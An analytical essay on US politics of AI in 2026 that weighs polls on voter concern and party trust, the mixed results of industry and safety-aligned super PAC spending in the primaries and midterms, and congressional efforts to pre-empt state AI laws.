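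Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI. By contrast, she says, most voters ignore cryptocurrency, so a super PAC could punish that industry's critics without provoking a backlash. The two rankings suggest that her claim, made in June, was premature. But she was describing a trend, and Blue Rose also found AI gaining importance.

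Data centres already seem to matter more to voters than AI in general does. In exit polls at the November midterms, over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, although other issues mattered more, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This doesn't contradict AI's low rank in September, because voters can easily call an issue a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly. Data centres also affect people where they live, so a voter can oppose one because of its noise or water use without having any opinion about China.

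### Which party voters trust

Three polls from September 2026 seem to disagree about which party voters trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times and Siena poll found Republicans ahead 42% to 40%. The Associated Press and NORC found Democrats ahead 23% to 21%, and Rasmussen Reports found Democrats with a significant advantage.

The first two results are compatible, because both leads are within the margin of error. The percentages differ so much because 39% of respondents in the Associated Press and NORC poll said they trusted neither party. Most people with no real preference probably name a party when a poll does not offer "neither". Rasmussen surveyed likely voters, and the Democrats' supporters may have been more eager to vote that year, but this would explain only part of a large lead.

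The near tie is still a relatively good result for Republicans, because AI was the only issue on which they led in the New York Times/Siena poll. Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and by 8 on the cost of living. There is little reason to credit the race argument for this. Rothschild describes the Democrats as having no common position on AI, which may make people hesitant to trust them on it. Republicans also trailed by 32 points among voters under 30, the age group that cares least about American leadership in AI.

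### Money in the primaries

Leading the Future, the industry-funded super PAC that opposes state AI laws, at first seemed to do well. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reports that all three Republicans the PAC supported in Texas and North Carolina won their primaries in March. In Georgia it spent $1.1 million helping two Republicans win nominations for safe seats. It did less well in Democratic primaries. In Illinois it supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In Oregon it supported Representative Val Hoyle, who won.

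The group's most expensive primary was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where it spent about $8 million against Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Groups that favour stronger safeguards spent $19 million supporting him, according to Rogelberg. Most of that money came from Public First (not the British research firm of the same name), a network with significant backing from Anthropic.

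Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed and Public First had backed, lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. But Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, and on election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who believes the attacks helped Bores. Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and he lost by a few thousand votes. Calvin may be right that some voters resented the spending, but Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future did, and their advertisements could also explain his rise. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

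Two primaries in Utah on the same day show how hard it is to tell from such results whether voters support racing China. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won after defying the White House, which had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Representative Blake Moore also won, against an opponent who had attacked his position on a huge proposed data centre. Moore stressed that data centres matter to national security, which is close to the race argument, but he also wanted local communities to have a say over water and other resources.

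### The November midterms

Before the midterms, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called them the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats then won control of Congress, while super PACs that favour rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Two affiliates of Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the group's largest spending on a competitive race. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either side lost. Sam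 Altman, whose colleague Greg Brockman is one of Leading the Future's main donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

However, a Republican who lost in November may have lost because of Trump. In a survey of about 80,000 voters reported in WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most called the economy or the state of democracy the country's top issue. About four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump, and just under two in ten to express support. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, blames the Iran war and rising costs for undermining the president's agenda. The groups that want stronger AI safeguards also supported Republicans who lost, and nobody would take those defeats as votes against safeguards.

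Ohio's 2024 and 2026 Senate races show how much the national mood can matter. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, spent $40 million to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown, and he lost. He won in 2026 even though the industry spent $64 million against him. Voters are unlikely to have changed their minds about cryptocurrency that much in two years.

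Exit polls can't easily show how much the issue of data centres helped Democrats. CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown. But Democrats may already be more likely to oppose data centres, in which case opponents would tend to vote for Brown even if nobody chose a candidate because of the issue.

Overall win rates are no more informative than single races, because super PACs choose where to spend and can back likely winners. Fairshake claimed that it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She finds that AI super PACs also won the safe races, while most of their spending in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future spent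 about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Researchers can learn what voters think of the race argument from an election only if the candidates disagree about it, voters know that they disagree, and little else sets the candidates apart. The contest in New York's 12th district did not meet the first condition because the two leading candidates largely agreed about AI. The South Carolina contest did not meet the third because the candidates belonged to different parties in a year when many people were voting against the president.

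### Would voters punish support for pre-emption?

In their survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone used an experiment to separate the effect of a candidate's position on AI from everything else about the candidate. They gave each respondent one hypothetical candidate for 2026, with a randomly chosen party and position. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

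Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters both favoured candidates who supported liability. Harris voters opposed candidates who supported pre-emption. Trump voters were fairly neutral about pre-emption nationally, but they opposed Republican candidates who supported it in the 17 states where Trump had done best and favoured such candidates in Democratic states.

This could worry a Republican in a safe seat, who has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. But Toscano and Stone divided the whole country into red, purple and blue states only after noticing that Republicans in their six focus states differed from Republicans elsewhere. Looking for differences after seeing the data makes chance findings more likely. Respondents also reacted to a single fact about an imaginary candidate. Toscano and Stone advise being skeptical of what people say about changing their vote, though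 they trust the comparison between positions.

The institute had also asked about pre-emption in June, September and November 2025, in polls of 1,000 to 2,000 people. It found strong opposition in both parties, with opponents outnumbering supporters by about three to one in June and November. In September it found a nine-to-one majority for putting child safety measures ahead of laws that would advance the AI industry, such as pre-emption. That result is weak evidence of opposition to pre-emption, because people would put protecting children ahead of almost anything. The January 2026 survey used more neutral wording, and 62% of voters agreed that states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes.

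None of the positions in the candidate experiment mentioned China. A candidate who said that fifty sets of state rules would help China win might do better than one who simply wanted to limit state laws.

### From a moratorium to a federal bill

The race argument has so far failed to persuade Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to add pre-emption to bills that Congress had to pass, first as the ten-year moratorium and then through the annual defence bill. After both attempts failed, Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December. In it, he told David Sacks and the director of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress, which shows that the administration still wanted a law.

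Later proposals offered more regulation in exchange for pre-emption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have applied to state laws on AI development and required audits of leading companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

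A Senate draft in September went further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give the industry the single national law it asked for, though possibly a stricter one than any state has passed. Sacks has described federal approval of new models as a way to lose the race.

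Voters who opposed the 2025 moratorium might accept this bargain, because the Senate draft would replace the state laws with federal safety rules. The institute's 2025 polls can't show how people would react to the newer proposals, and no published poll appears to cover the Senate draft.

Congress had not passed a federal standard by early December 2026. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September, but no quick path to a law. Democrats will hold both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though she thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so a strict law would need either his signature or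 many Republican votes.

### Why policy can differ from majority opinion

Policy can stay far from majority opinion for years if few people vote on the issue. CBS News found that most Republicans in November opposed a data centre in their area, but that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Republican members of Congress lean towards supporting data centres, averaging 3.64 on a five-point scale from sceptic to booster, compared with 1.97 for Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). If members can disagree with their own voters about local data centres, they can surely do so about safety tests for AI models, which few voters will ever see.

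People who want to vote based on AI may not know which party to choose. Many people trust neither party, and both include supporters and opponents of strict AI rules. There may also be no candidate who shares their views on both AI and the economy, and most people in that position will vote based on the economy.

AI companies and their investors, by contrast, care enough about AI policy to spend tens of millions of dollars on it. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, even if the advertisements changed few votes. But the signal weakens when a group's preferred candidates lose. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to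 a backlash from both parties.

Opponents of federal rules also benefit when Congress does nothing. They only need to stop a bill in one chamber or persuade the president to veto it, while supporters have to win at every stage. A majority that supports "safety rules" may disagree about which rules it wants or whether a federal law should replace state laws.

These obstacles mattered less when voters could decide an issue directly. In November they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Republicans could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. The measures were probably in places where opposition was already strong, so the count overstates national opposition. They were also about local construction, where China's progress may seem a distant concern.

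When Congress does nothing, states can still pass the safety rules that most voters say they want, as New York did with the RAISE Act. Pre-emption without federal rules would stop states from doing this, and those voters would have to wait for Congress to act.
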